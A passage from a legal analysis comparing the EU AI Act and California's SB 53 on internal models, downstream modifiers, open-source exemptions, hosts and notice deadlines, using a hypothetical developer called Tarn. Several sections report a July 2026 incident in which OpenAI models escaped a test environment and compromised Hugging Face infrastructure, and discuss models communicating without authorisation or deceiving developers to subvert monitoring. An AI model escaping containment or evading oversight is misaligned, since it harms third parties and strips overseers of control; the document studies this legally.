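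It is also unclear whether a subsidiary is a third party. The statute defines an affiliate as a company under common control, but its definitions use the term only in adding up revenue. Tarn could argue that a subsidiary in San Francisco belongs to the same enterprise, but a subsidiary is normally a separate legal person.

California's law does not treat purely internal use as deployment, but it regulates such use separately. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which distinguishes use from deployment. Another provision, quoted by Pistillo, requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Act has no such express rule.

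### Models that stay inside the company

This difference became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). OpenAI's own report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that it used only internally. This led Andrš (2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*) to argue in the legal publication Lawfare that the AI Act may cover such models, and that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. She considers this especially important because developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next ones.

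Pistillo had worked through the legal argument before the incident. He argues that engineers can do little with bare weights, so the company connects the model to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of an AI system. When staff in the Union start using that system, the company has put it into service there for its own use. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. The duties on general-purpose models would then apply, even though no customer has had access to the model.

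He also considers a shorter argument, that "placing on the market" itself includes use in the provider's own business. A 2023 EU regulation gives this reading some support by defining commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. But Pistillo doubts it, because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

Zhang Ying interprets the Act the opposite way in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Commission's first use of its enforcement powers. She combines the definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and placing on the market, and concludes that the duties apply only once a model is on the market. They may therefore not cover a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release. She regards this as a structural gap in a law written for finished models.

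The operative articles mostly favour her reading. In ordinary language, supply requires a recipient, and a market requires someone outside the company. Lawmakers wrote Article 2(1)(a) to cover providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but in the same sentence they mentioned only placing on the market for models.

The Act's definition for systems includes supply "for own use", so the word "supply" does not always require two parties. This weakens the argument from "supply", but lawmakers left "for own use" out of the definition for models, which limits how much the point helps Andrš's side.

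Recital 97 is the best evidence that internal use can trigger the duties on models, because its exemption for inessential internal processes would otherwise be largely pointless. The sentence on a provider's own systems is equally direct. But both come from recitals, which cannot override an article. A court would have to decide whether recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means or adds a case that the definition doesn't contain.

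Even if a court accepted the recital, many internal uses would remain exempt. The exemption for purely internal processes considerably limits Pistillo's conclusion, but he mentions it only in a footnote. A system that helps lawyers in a company's Brussels office search old contracts is in service in the Union, but it is probably neither essential to a product nor a threat to anyone's rights.

Pistillo also argues that if internal general-purpose models were exempt along with the systems built on them, the Act would apply to internal systems that contain weaker, specialised models and exempt the most capable ones. That strange result is a good reason to prefer coverage where the text allows both readings. But the Act defines systemic risk in terms of harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of models with customers. Recital 110, however,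 favours coverage, because it lists models that train other models among the sources of risk, and such training can happen entirely inside a laboratory.

### Research on a model and research with it

A developer that uses an unreleased model to write code for its successor might rely on the research exemptions, but they help less than their wording suggests. Article 2(8) covers research "regarding" a model, which includes testing the model but doesn't obviously include using the finished model as a tool to build another.

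Article 2(6) covers research with a model, but only scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes this from "product-oriented" research, and the Act defines neither term. Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, where scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research is done to develop a product or improve its manufacture. He counts interpretability research, the study of how a model computes its answers, as scientific. Research into making better use of the chips in a training run would be product-oriented.

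The analogy has limits. CERN's particle accelerator is used for pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. The words "specifically developed" and "sole purpose" are a more reliable guide. A commercial laboratory's general research model will rarely meet them, because the laboratory also hopes the model will improve its products.

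Article 3(63) helps developers more, because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market and does not require the research to be scientific. Recital 97 would limit this to models used solely for such activities, but the word "sole" does not appear in the article. The article's wording favours Tarn if its unreleased model only helps engineers build the next one, but Tarn has a much weaker case if the finance and personnel departments use it too.

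### What a developer should assume

The case for coverage is strongest when a model runs inside a system that staff in the Union use, and a service or people's rights depend on that system. A company in that position should assume that the Commission will apply the Act. The case is weakest for a model that never leaves a laboratory abroad and is used only for research.

For a foreign developer, where its staff are may therefore matter more than where its servers are. If Tarn opens a sales office in Paris and lets the staff there use its internal agent, it has arguably put a system into service in the Union. Letting only engineers in its home country log in does not have that effect. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, which might include research results that Tarn sends to Paris. But that provision applies to systems and does not establish that the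 model behind the output has been placed on the market.

Many developers have a more immediate reason for caution, because an internal version may belong to a model that is already on sale. Tarn could sell a cautious version in Munich and keep a more capable one, trained further from the same weights, for its own engineers. In the Commission's view, these are stages of one model, and Tarn must assess systemic risk throughout that model's lifecycle, even if it has never offered the internal version to anyone. This argument doesn't need a broad reading of "market", but it fails if the internal model comes from a separate pre-training run.

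### The Hugging Face incident under the two laws

The incident happened during an evaluation, which Article 2(8) would normally exempt if the model had not reached the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the model did reach real computers. But that phrase seems to describe a deliberate trial rather than an escape from an isolated test environment, since the Act defines a written plan for such testing, with objectives and a duration.

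OpenAI's research model could still fall under the Act if it shared a pre-training run with a released model, or if staff in the Union used it in a system that met the conditions above. OpenAI's reference to the "broadest" role implies that other models took part. If any of those were on the Union market, the duties applied to them anyway.

Herbosch argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office and the public. A company may inform a regulator as a precaution or because of its other models, so the disclosure does not show that OpenAI accepted a duty to report on an unreleased model.

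The Commission has not settled the matter either. On 29 August 2026, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to providers of advanced models. According to Huxiu, the first request concerned systemic risk, and more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three already sell models in the Union, so the Commission can question them as providers of those models without deciding whether an internal model is also on the market.

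Under California law, the break-in was not a deployment, because OpenAI had not made the model available for Hugging Face, a third party, to use. The state's definition of a critical safety incident does not depend on deployment, so an internal model can cause one. Most of the definition's categories require serious consequences, such as bodily injury from a loss of control or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

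The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Huxiu reports that OpenAI acknowledged unauthorised communication by its models, but such communication is not necessarily deceptive. If the models did deceive OpenAI, it is not obvious that the exclusion would apply, because the evaluation was a test of hacking skill. Whether the incident falls into this category would depend on what the logs show about how the models avoided oversight.

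### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected and vetted partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with strong hacking abilities, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company limited access to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether the model was on the Union market, so the following analysis relies on the two definitions.

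This was probably a deployment under California's definition. The partners were third parties, and if they used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, they were using it for their own purposes, even if Anthropic learned something from the results. Anthropic could rely on the exclusion only for partners whose main task was to test the model itself.

In the European Union, the answer depends mainly on where the partners could use the model. If one of them could use it in the Union for its business, Anthropic had probably placed it on the market there. Vetting partners carefully or giving them free access would not change that. If every partner worked outside the Union, the model was probably not on the Union market, unless a partner built it into a product for sale there or Anthropic's own internal use matched the Commission's ninth example. A partner that used Mythos to repair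 software and then sold the repaired software in Europe would have supplied the repair, not the model.

Mondaq compares the limited access with the staged access that guidance on systemic risk recommends. The comparison is apt, but providers use staged access to manage the risks of a release, so a model with limited access may still have been released.

### Blocking users by region

A developer can also try to stay out of a law's scope by refusing customers from a region. The European Commission accepts this in one situation, when another firm builds the model into a product for the Union. The original developer does not become the provider if it has excluded distribution and use in the Union in a "clear and unequivocal way". The same reasoning should help a developer that turns away direct customers. Tarn could exclude the Union in its contracts, refuse accounts from there and check billing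 addresses. If it did, a few users who disguised their location would not show that Tarn had supplied the Union market. Thousands of subscribers with French bank cards would be much stronger evidence that it had.

Tarn has to put the regional block in place before the first supply, because turning customers away afterwards cannot undo a placing on the market. Supplying the model to a third party anywhere is enough to meet California's definition, so a regional block has no effect there. The block may still help Tarn argue that it is outside California's jurisdiction.

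The table assumes that Tarn has not already released the model or an earlier version of it.

| Case | Has Tarn placed the model on the Union market? | Has Tarn deployed it under California's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Public API, open to customers in both places | Yes | Yes |
| Closed test with commercial partners | Probably, if a partner in the Union uses the model in its business | Yes, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model |
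| External evaluation before release | Probably not, if the evaluators only test the model | No |
| Internal coding agent | Disputed; more likely if staff in the Union use it and a service there depends on it | No, though large frontier developers must manage the risks of internal use |
| Service that blocks users in the Union and California | Probably not, if the exclusion is clear and works | Yes, if a third party anywhere else can use it |

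## Finding who is responsible for a model someone else trained

A regional block keeps Tarn from selling to customers in the EU, but another company can license the model elsewhere and bring it in. Several firms may then have handled the model: the one that trained it, perhaps one that adjusted it, and others that run it or sell products containing it. European law puts the duties on whichever of them counts as the model's provider. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act's enforcement framework has been active since 2 August. California law puts duties only on the company that trained the model.

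### When a product brings the model into the Union

Suppose Tarn licenses its model to a software company in Singapore. The company builds the model into a program that assesses insurance claims and sells the program to an insurer in Vienna. Tarn has never dealt with anyone in Europe. Under the European Commission's guidelines, finding the provider takes four steps.

1. Tarn supplies the model to the software company outside the Union. That supply alone does not put the model on the Union market.
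2. The software company sells its program in Vienna. The Commission now regards the model inside the program as being on the Union market too.
3. Tarn is the model's provider, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union. The exclusion has to cover products that other firms build for the Union as well as the bare model.
4. If Tarn did exclude the Union in that way, the software company is the model's provider.

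In any case, the software company is the provider of the program, and the insurer is only a user. The program is an AI system, which brings separate duties.

If Tarn excluded the Union, the rule means the software company has to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it has never seen. Because Tarn's model is in the systemic-risk class, the software company must also notify the Commission and evaluate the model for dangerous abilities. The Commission limits the duties of a firm that modifies a model to the modification, but it does not limit the duties of a firm that only builds the model into a product. Before selling in Vienna, the software company should therefore get the information from Tarn by contract or persuade Tarn to lift the exclusion.

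### Licences that exclude Europe

The Commission does not give any sample wording for a clear exclusion. Two companies have published licences that one can hold against its test.

Meta restricted its Llama 3.2 models in the Union in September 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, "are not being granted" to people domiciled in the Union or companies with their principal place of business there. People in the Union may still use products that contain the models. Meta cited "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. Meta also blocked access to the Llama 3.2 downloads from the Union, according to a notice on the download pages quoted in Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*.

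Meta's exclusion probably fails the Commission's test. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* permits firms based outside the Union to sell products in the Union that contain the models, and permits developers in their European offices to work on them. An exclusion has to cover those products. If an American firm sells a Llama 4 product in Vienna, Meta is therefore likely to be the model's provider. Meta wrote these clauses before the Commission published its test in July 2025, so it may not have been trying to meet that test.

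Tencent (2025) came much closer with HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator released on 28 September 2025. Its licence "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Licensees may not use, modify or distribute the model or display its output there, and they may offer it to others, including through an API, only in the remaining territory. A company that built the model into a product offered in Vienna would breach the licence and, on the Commission's reasoning, would itself become the provider.

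Contract terms may not be enough on their own. Slaughter and May point to draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI systems, which suggest that a provider can't simply rely on its terms of use. That discussion concerns systems whose output reaches the Union, which is a different question, but a developer that forbids European use and leaves the files open for download in Paris has a similar problem. Tarn would be safer if it backed its licence with a regional block and acted against licensees it knew were selling in the Union.

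Both companies have since released models without a regional exclusion. Tencent released its Hy3 language model under the Apache 2.0 licence on 6 July 2026 (Willison, *tencent/Hy3*, 2026). It dropped the geographical restrictions it had placed on the April preview, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. Tencent is working with a South Korean company, Cafe24, to offer the model, although Tencent's 2025 licence had excluded South Korea. Meta released Muse Glimmer, also under Apache 2.0, on 10 August (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Apache 2.0 permits use worldwide, so neither company could use that licence to show that it had excluded the Union.

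### The one-third rule

Many firms modify a model before they use it. In the usual case, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company specialises the model for an industry or task and then builds it into its own system. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

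Tarn's total under the European counting rules is 1.01×10^26 operations, and a third of that is about 3.4×10^25. Each token of further training takes 3×10^12 operations, so a modifier would have to train the model on more than 11 trillion tokens to exceed that third. Tarn's entire pre-training used 28 trillion.

The number of parameters affects both the original training compute and the modifier's, so it largely cancels out when the two are compared. For a dense model, a modifier reaches the threshold roughly when it trains on a third as much text as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold because, with a fixed number of operations, a firm that modified a large model would have reached it with much less data than a firm that modified a small one.

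If the modifier can't be expected to know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fallback threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25, or 3.3×10^24 operations, which is 1.1 trillion tokens for Tarn's model. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 operations.

| Further training of Tarn's model | Operations | Is the modifier a provider if it knows Tarn's total? | Is it a provider if it can't know or estimate the total? |
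|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion tokens | 1.5×10^23 | No | No |
| 5 trillion tokens | 1.5×10^25 | No | Yes |
| 12 trillion tokens | 3.6×10^25 | Yes | Yes |

A hospital group that fine-tunes the model on 50 billion tokens of medical text uses about 0.15% of Tarn's total, so it is not a provider whether or not it knows that total. A translation company that trains the model on 5 trillion tokens of European languages is a provider only if it doesn't know Tarn's total, even though the work and the resulting weights are the same in both cases.

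Not knowing how much compute the original developer used lowers the modifier's threshold tenfold here, because Tarn used about ten times the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The drop can be much larger for a model just below the systemic-risk class. If the original developer used 9×10^24 operations, the modifier's threshold falls from 3×10^24 to 3.3×10^22, which is 90 times lower.

The fallback has some logic. A model with systemic risk has normally used at least 10^25 operations, so a modifier that stays below a third of that amount is also below a third of the true figure. But the rule can hold the modifier to a lower threshold just because the developer hasn't disclosed its training compute. Tarn could easily prevent this by stating the figure in the contract. Anyone who downloads open weights can usually work out the number of parameters from the files, and then needs only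 the number of training tokens to make a rough estimate of the compute. A modifier should look for the token count before it assumes that the lower threshold applies.

The rules are less clear when a firm makes several small modifications. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission has not said whether the firm must add them together, and advises firms to keep a running total because the Act measures training compute cumulatively. It is also unclear how the rules apply when different firms each make a small change to the previous firm's version.

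A single modification can also leave it unclear who should notify the Commission. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and another firm adds 2.5×10^24. The addition is less than a third of the original compute, so the modifier is not a provider by the compute test. Yet the modified model has now taken 1.05×10^25 operations, which is above the systemic-risk threshold, and the original developer may not know about the additional training. The Commission might treat the modifier as a provider anyway, since the test is whether the change was significant and one-third is only an indicator.

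### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

The one-third rule applies to a firm that modifies the model independently of the original provider, so a contractor that fine-tunes the model on Tarn's behalf does not count as a separate modifier. The modifier's identity is less clear when customers fine-tune a model through an API. For example, a retailer in Madrid might upload 20,000 sample conversations to Tarn's service. Tarn's servers train a special version on them and store its weights, and the retailer can only send requests to that version.

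In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission says that who counts as the modifier must be assessed case by case, but suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis Tarn is probably the modifier, because the retailer can neither copy the new weights nor run them elsewhere. The special version would then be a further stage of Tarn's own model, and Tarn's documentation would have to cover it. The retailer could instead be considered the modifier, because it chose the data and therefore decided what the model learned, and Tarn might know very little about the conversations in that data.

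The Frankfurt bank that wants a copy on its own machines is a simpler case. If it fine-tunes that copy for its own purposes, it controls the new weights and is the modifier. The same should be true if it rents the machines from a cloud company and only the bank can use or move the files.

### What the modifier and the original provider each owe

A modifier that becomes a provider can limit its technical documentation to the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary to the data it used for that modification. These limits are sensible, because the modifier may have no access to Tarn's training records. A firm outside the Union that becomes a provider by modifying a model must also appoint a representative in the Union.

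The relief is smaller for a model with systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model is also among the most capable, so the modifier has to notify the Commission, assess systemic risk and reduce it. The modifier can hardly confine that work to its own changes, because finding out whether the modified model helps people build weapons, for example, requires testing the whole model. Tarn keeps its duties for the original model, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* confirms that both firms may have to comply.

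The Commission has not said who is responsible for changes below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. This has some support, because the Commission justifies the modifier's duties above the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the systemic risk. That implies that the original provider should allow for smaller modifications in its own assessment. It doesn't follow that Tarn must document every customer's fine-tuning, which would be impossible if customers did it privately.

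Orrick recommends that a provider's contracts require modifiers to report their changes, allow audits and compensate the provider for any fines they cause. It also suggests an exception, based on the Blue Guide, under which a licensee that sells a modified model under its own name becomes the provider however small the change. This is a reasonable warning to anyone who renames a model, but the point is not settled. The Commission states in its guidelines that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, and under the Act's definition a provider must have developed the model, or had it developed, as well as put its name on it.

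### The exemption for open-source models

A provider that releases a model openly may not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for firms that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the Union. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about either.

To qualify for the exemption, the licence must allow anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research, or that require a company to seek separate permission once it has a certain number of users. Tencent's 2025 licence has such a limit, at 100 million monthly users, so it would not have qualified even without the regional exclusion. Licences may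 include safety restrictions that are proportionate and don't discriminate.

The provider also may not charge for the model. Showing advertisements on the only site that hosts it counts as charging, and demanding users' personal data usually does too. Optional paid services are allowed, so a developer could publish its weights and sell API access to people who don't want to run the model themselves.

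Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, says in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) that Muse Glimmer has a true open-source licence but is not fully open source, because Meta released only the weights. The European exemption, however, requires a developer to publish only the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, not the training data.

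The exemption never covers a model with systemic risk, so Tarn would gain nothing from it by publishing its weights. Hugging Face describes Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from its larger Muse model. If Muse has systemic risk, Glimmer's eligibility for the exemption is uncertain because it is unclear how to classify distilled models.

This exemption also makes it difficult for open-source developers to follow Orrick's contractual advice. Tarn can demand audit rights from a bank that licenses a closed model, but an open-source developer that demanded them from everyone who modified its model would probably lose the exemption.

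### Firms that only host a model

In the European Union, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the model's provider, and the repository's owner does not become one by storing the files. A company does not become a model's provider merely by running it for customers, since it has not developed the model. If the company also builds a chatbot around the model, it is the provider of that chatbot as a system, and the steps in the Vienna example determine who is the provider of the model.

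A developer that excludes the Union from its model's permitted regions could leave a gap in responsibility. The Commission holds a firm responsible if it builds the excluded model into a system, but does not say who is responsible when a host ignores the exclusion and offers only API access in the Union. Such a host supplies the model but did not train it and perhaps has not built a system. A court might extend the rule to the host, but the host doesn't easily fit the Act's definition of a provider.

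California's SB 53 defines frontier developers by whether they train a model, so a company that only runs someone else's model is outside the definition, even if it serves millions of Californians.

The law is less clear about a host that also fine-tunes the model. California counts the compute of the original training run together with later fine-tuning, and the statute does not plainly require the same company to have done both. On a literal reading, a start-up that briefly fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 operations might count as having trained a frontier model. A court would probably avoid that result, since the law is aimed at a few large developers, but California has no one-third rule to exclude the start-up.

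### Chinese models on American servers

These questions affect many ordinary businesses, which now run or build on models that Chinese companies trained. By mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models, according to the National Law Review. That figure covers only one platform and does not show where the models ran. The same article reports that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Government projects also build on Qwen, including Singapore's SEA-LION, whose developers switched to it, and K2 Think from the United Arab Emirates.

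A US government evaluation found that downloads of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets an American host serve the model commercially without asking Z.ai for permission.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A host in Oregon downloads them and sells access to customers in San Francisco. California's SB 53 requires the laboratory to publish a report, but the state may be unable to enforce that duty abroad. The state could easily enforce the law against the host, but SB 53 places no duties on the host. China instead puts its main duties on the firm that offers the service to the public.

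The European Union has a milder form of the same problem. The Chinese laboratory would be the model's provider there, and for a model this large it would have to appoint a representative. If the model were smaller and qualified as open source, the laboratory would not need one, and the Commission would have to pursue it in China about a model that an American company was serving in Munich.

Defenders of California's choice can cite SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Duties on hosts could cause a similar problem if small companies couldn't meet them and stopped offering open models. A host also can't describe how a foreign laboratory trained its model or assessed the risks. Supporters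 regard SB 53 as a first step, and California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions, though only the legislature can adopt them.

Hosts should not be exempt from reporting incidents just because they don't know how a model was trained. That is a good reason not to make them write reports about training, but they could report what happened on their own servers without knowing anything about the training data. Meta explains that it can't see what goes into or comes out of a Llama model once someone has downloaded it. If a customer uses such a model for an attack, the host may have logs of it, but the developer will have nothing. California requires its Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public, so a host can report voluntarily.

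## Filing notices and reports on time

A company that knows it is a model's provider in Europe, or a frontier developer in California, still has to work out when its notices and reports are due. A deadline can start when the company plans a very large training run, when it releases the model, when its own staff use the model, or when something goes wrong. Lawyers usually work on a release, so they are unlikely to overlook the duties that come with it. The European notice about training is easier to miss because it can fall due before the model exists, when only the engineers and whoever approves their budget know the model is planned.

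### Notice before training

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model whose training passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks begin when the model passes the threshold or when "it becomes known" that it will. According to Recital 112, providers can know this before training ends because large runs take considerable planning and developers set aside the chips in advance. The Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the total before the large pre-training run and to notify based on that estimate.

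In the Commission's view, the notice period starts once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold, even if the provider isn't certain. The day the board approves the compute budget is a natural starting date, but if the provider reserved the chips in January and the board's February vote was a formality, the Commission could count from January. The provider should record who made the compute estimate and when, because it may have to prove the date later.

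The notice can be short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant digits and describes how the provider estimated it, including any approximations used where exact data was missing. The provider sends the notice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office has practical guidance on the procedure, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

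A provider that wants to contest the systemic-risk classification can send its arguments with the notice. It should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the amount of training data and the tools the model will use. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, so contesting the classification gives it no extra time to prepare. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision and hears its response. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

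If the Commission discovers that a provider failed to notify it of a model above the threshold, it can designate the model itself and fine the provider. The provider's duties then count from the day the model met the condition, which may be long before the designation, so the provider gains no time by staying silent.

The filing duties do not depend on where the model was trained. A training run in Texas counts the same as one in Finland, and the Commission's list of what the notice should cover does not include a location.

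### A laboratory with no plan to sell in Europe

The duty to notify can begin during training, or even before it, but the Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in its amended form in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A laboratory that is still planning its training run has not placed that model on any market, so it is unclear how it can owe a notice as the model's provider.

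A strict reading of the Act, under which nobody owes a notice before release, fits recital 112 poorly. On that reading, the words about future knowledge would still cover a provider that already sells a model trained with 8×10^24 operations and plans an update that will take it past 10^25. But the recital describes developers who plan a run and allocate compute for it, which fits a new model much better than an update. The strict reading would also deprive the Commission of the early warning that the deadline seems designed to give.

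On the opposite reading, anyone in the world who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must notify. A law about the Union market would then create a global register of training runs. This reading would also conflict with the Act's exclusion of models that developers use only for research before release.

As a compromise, the Commission's guidelines expect providers to notify if they are training, or planning to train, a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. On this reading, the developer's intention connects a training run abroad with the Union. The evidence for this reading is limited, because the phrase appears only in the passages about the transition in August 2025, when the duties began to apply, and the general passages on notification don't mention intention. Still, it is hard to see why intention would matter for a model in training that month but not for one started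 today. The reading based on intention is the best available, although the Court of Justice could reject it.

If a foreign laboratory has no settled plan to offer a model in Europe, its obligations depend on how undecided it really is. Suppose a public institute in Asia trains a large model for its own country's ministries and has never considered foreign customers. It has no obligations to the Commission, however large the model is. A commercial laboratory that has sold every earlier model worldwide is in a different position, even if its board has not yet chosen the countries for the next one. As evidence that it plans to sell in Europe, the Commission could point to revenue forecasts that include Europe, contracts that promise European customers access to future models, or the laboratory's existing representative in the Union, and keeping Europe out of the board's minutes would do little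 to counter this.

If the Asian institute decides two years after training to offer its model in Germany, the two-week deadline, read literally, will have passed before it had any reason to notify. The guidelines don't cover this case. The sensible solution is to count the two weeks from the decision to enter the Union market, since that is when the institute first takes on the role of a provider. If the release comes sooner than two weeks after the decision, the institute should notify before the release.

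A laboratory that realistically might release a model in Europe should notify at the start. Notifying doesn't oblige it to release anything, and it can state in the notice that it hasn't yet decided. The notice does reveal the size of a future model to a foreign authority. The Commission promises to keep confidential business information secret, but a laboratory whose own government considers such figures sensitive should ask that government first. A laboratory that has firmly decided to stay out of the Union has no such reason to notify, provided that it also keeps the model out of other firms' products there and that its internal use of the model doesn't count as placing it on the market.

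### The American order of 2023

The United States once tied a reporting duty to training itself. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report to the federal government if they were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order relied on the government's authority over companies rather than on a model's sale in a market, so it avoided the European question of whether a company intended to sell the model. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

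State laws now serve part of its purpose. California and New York use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but a developer in California must report when it releases a model, uses one internally or has an incident. A company can become a frontier developer there by starting a large training run, but starting the run doesn't create a duty to announce it. Of the duties described here, only the European notice can now be due before training starts.

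Without early federal notice of a training run, authorities lose months they could have used to hire experts and prepare tests. But a compute estimate reveals little about what the finished model will be able to do, whereas a report at release can include test results.

### What is due by the day of release

A provider established outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative there before releasing a model, wherever it trains. An American company that trains in Finland therefore needs a representative, but a French company that trains in Texas does not. Providers must also have the technical documentation, the copyright policy and the public summary of the training data ready for release, since these duties apply as soon as the model is on the market.

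If a provider placed a model on the Union market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. The European Commission applies this later date throughout the model's lifecycle, so an update released in 2026 may share the 2027 deadline if it comes from the same training run as a model the provider brought to market in early 2025. If a provider can no longer reconstruct some of an old model's training data, it does not have to retrain the model, but it must disclose and justify the gap in the copyright policy and the training summary.

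California requires a frontier developer to publish its transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model, wherever the model was trained. A launch in Japan also counts as deployment, so a developer that plans to reach California six months later should have the report ready for the Japanese launch.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers must register from November 2026. Computation done abroad also counts under the law. A developer should therefore check, well before it plans a launch in New York, whether it has to register.

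Illinois will require audits from 2028. A developer that trains in another country should expect an auditor to ask for records from that country, and it can't recreate them in 2028 if it discarded them in 2026. It makes sense to keep the compute estimates, test results and safety decisions for each model together, wherever the computers are.

### Internal use and incidents

California requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This duty can apply while a model is still secret, and it does not depend on where the model was trained. The alternative schedule is useful for a company whose assessments follow the stages of a project, but a company that chose to report once every two years would risk a dispute over whether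 that was "reasonable".

The AI Act does not require an equivalent quarterly report. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout each model's life, and the AI Office expects them to report on this without being asked. The AI Office also encourages informal contact during training. A provider that has signed the Code of Practice can point to the measures it took under the code. One that has not signed must explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code, and may receive more requests for information.

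The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The phrase doesn't specify a number of days, so the provider has to decide how much it needs to know before reporting. The European Commission counts as serious incidents any serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights, even by the model itself. It also counts malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

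It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that breaks into another company's computers while its own weights stay in place. "Related to the model" could mean a breach of the model's own security or a breach that the model caused. The Commission includes cybersecurity breaches because of what they may imply for the provider's duties to reduce risk and protect the model. That reasoning supports the wider meaning, since the provider's precautions have failed if a model escapes a test environment. If the model also damages the other company's property seriously enough, the provider has to report the incident on that ground anyway.

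In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission of their incidents before the legal question was settled. They did so before the public learned of the incidents, according to a Commission official in The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is good practice for any laboratory that may have to answer to several authorities. California's definition of a critical safety incident differs from the European one, but authorities in both places will want to know when the company discovered the problem, which model was involved, whom it affected and what the company has done since. A laboratory can prepare one factual account for both and argue later about whether it had to report.

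### Tarn's next model

Tarn wants to release a second model in the Union, California and New York in September 2027. The board approves the compute plan on 1 February. Pre-training will start on 1 March, last 100 days and use 8.4×10^25 operations. Further training over the summer will add 2×10^25, for a total of 1.04×10^26. All the training will take place in Tarn's home country.

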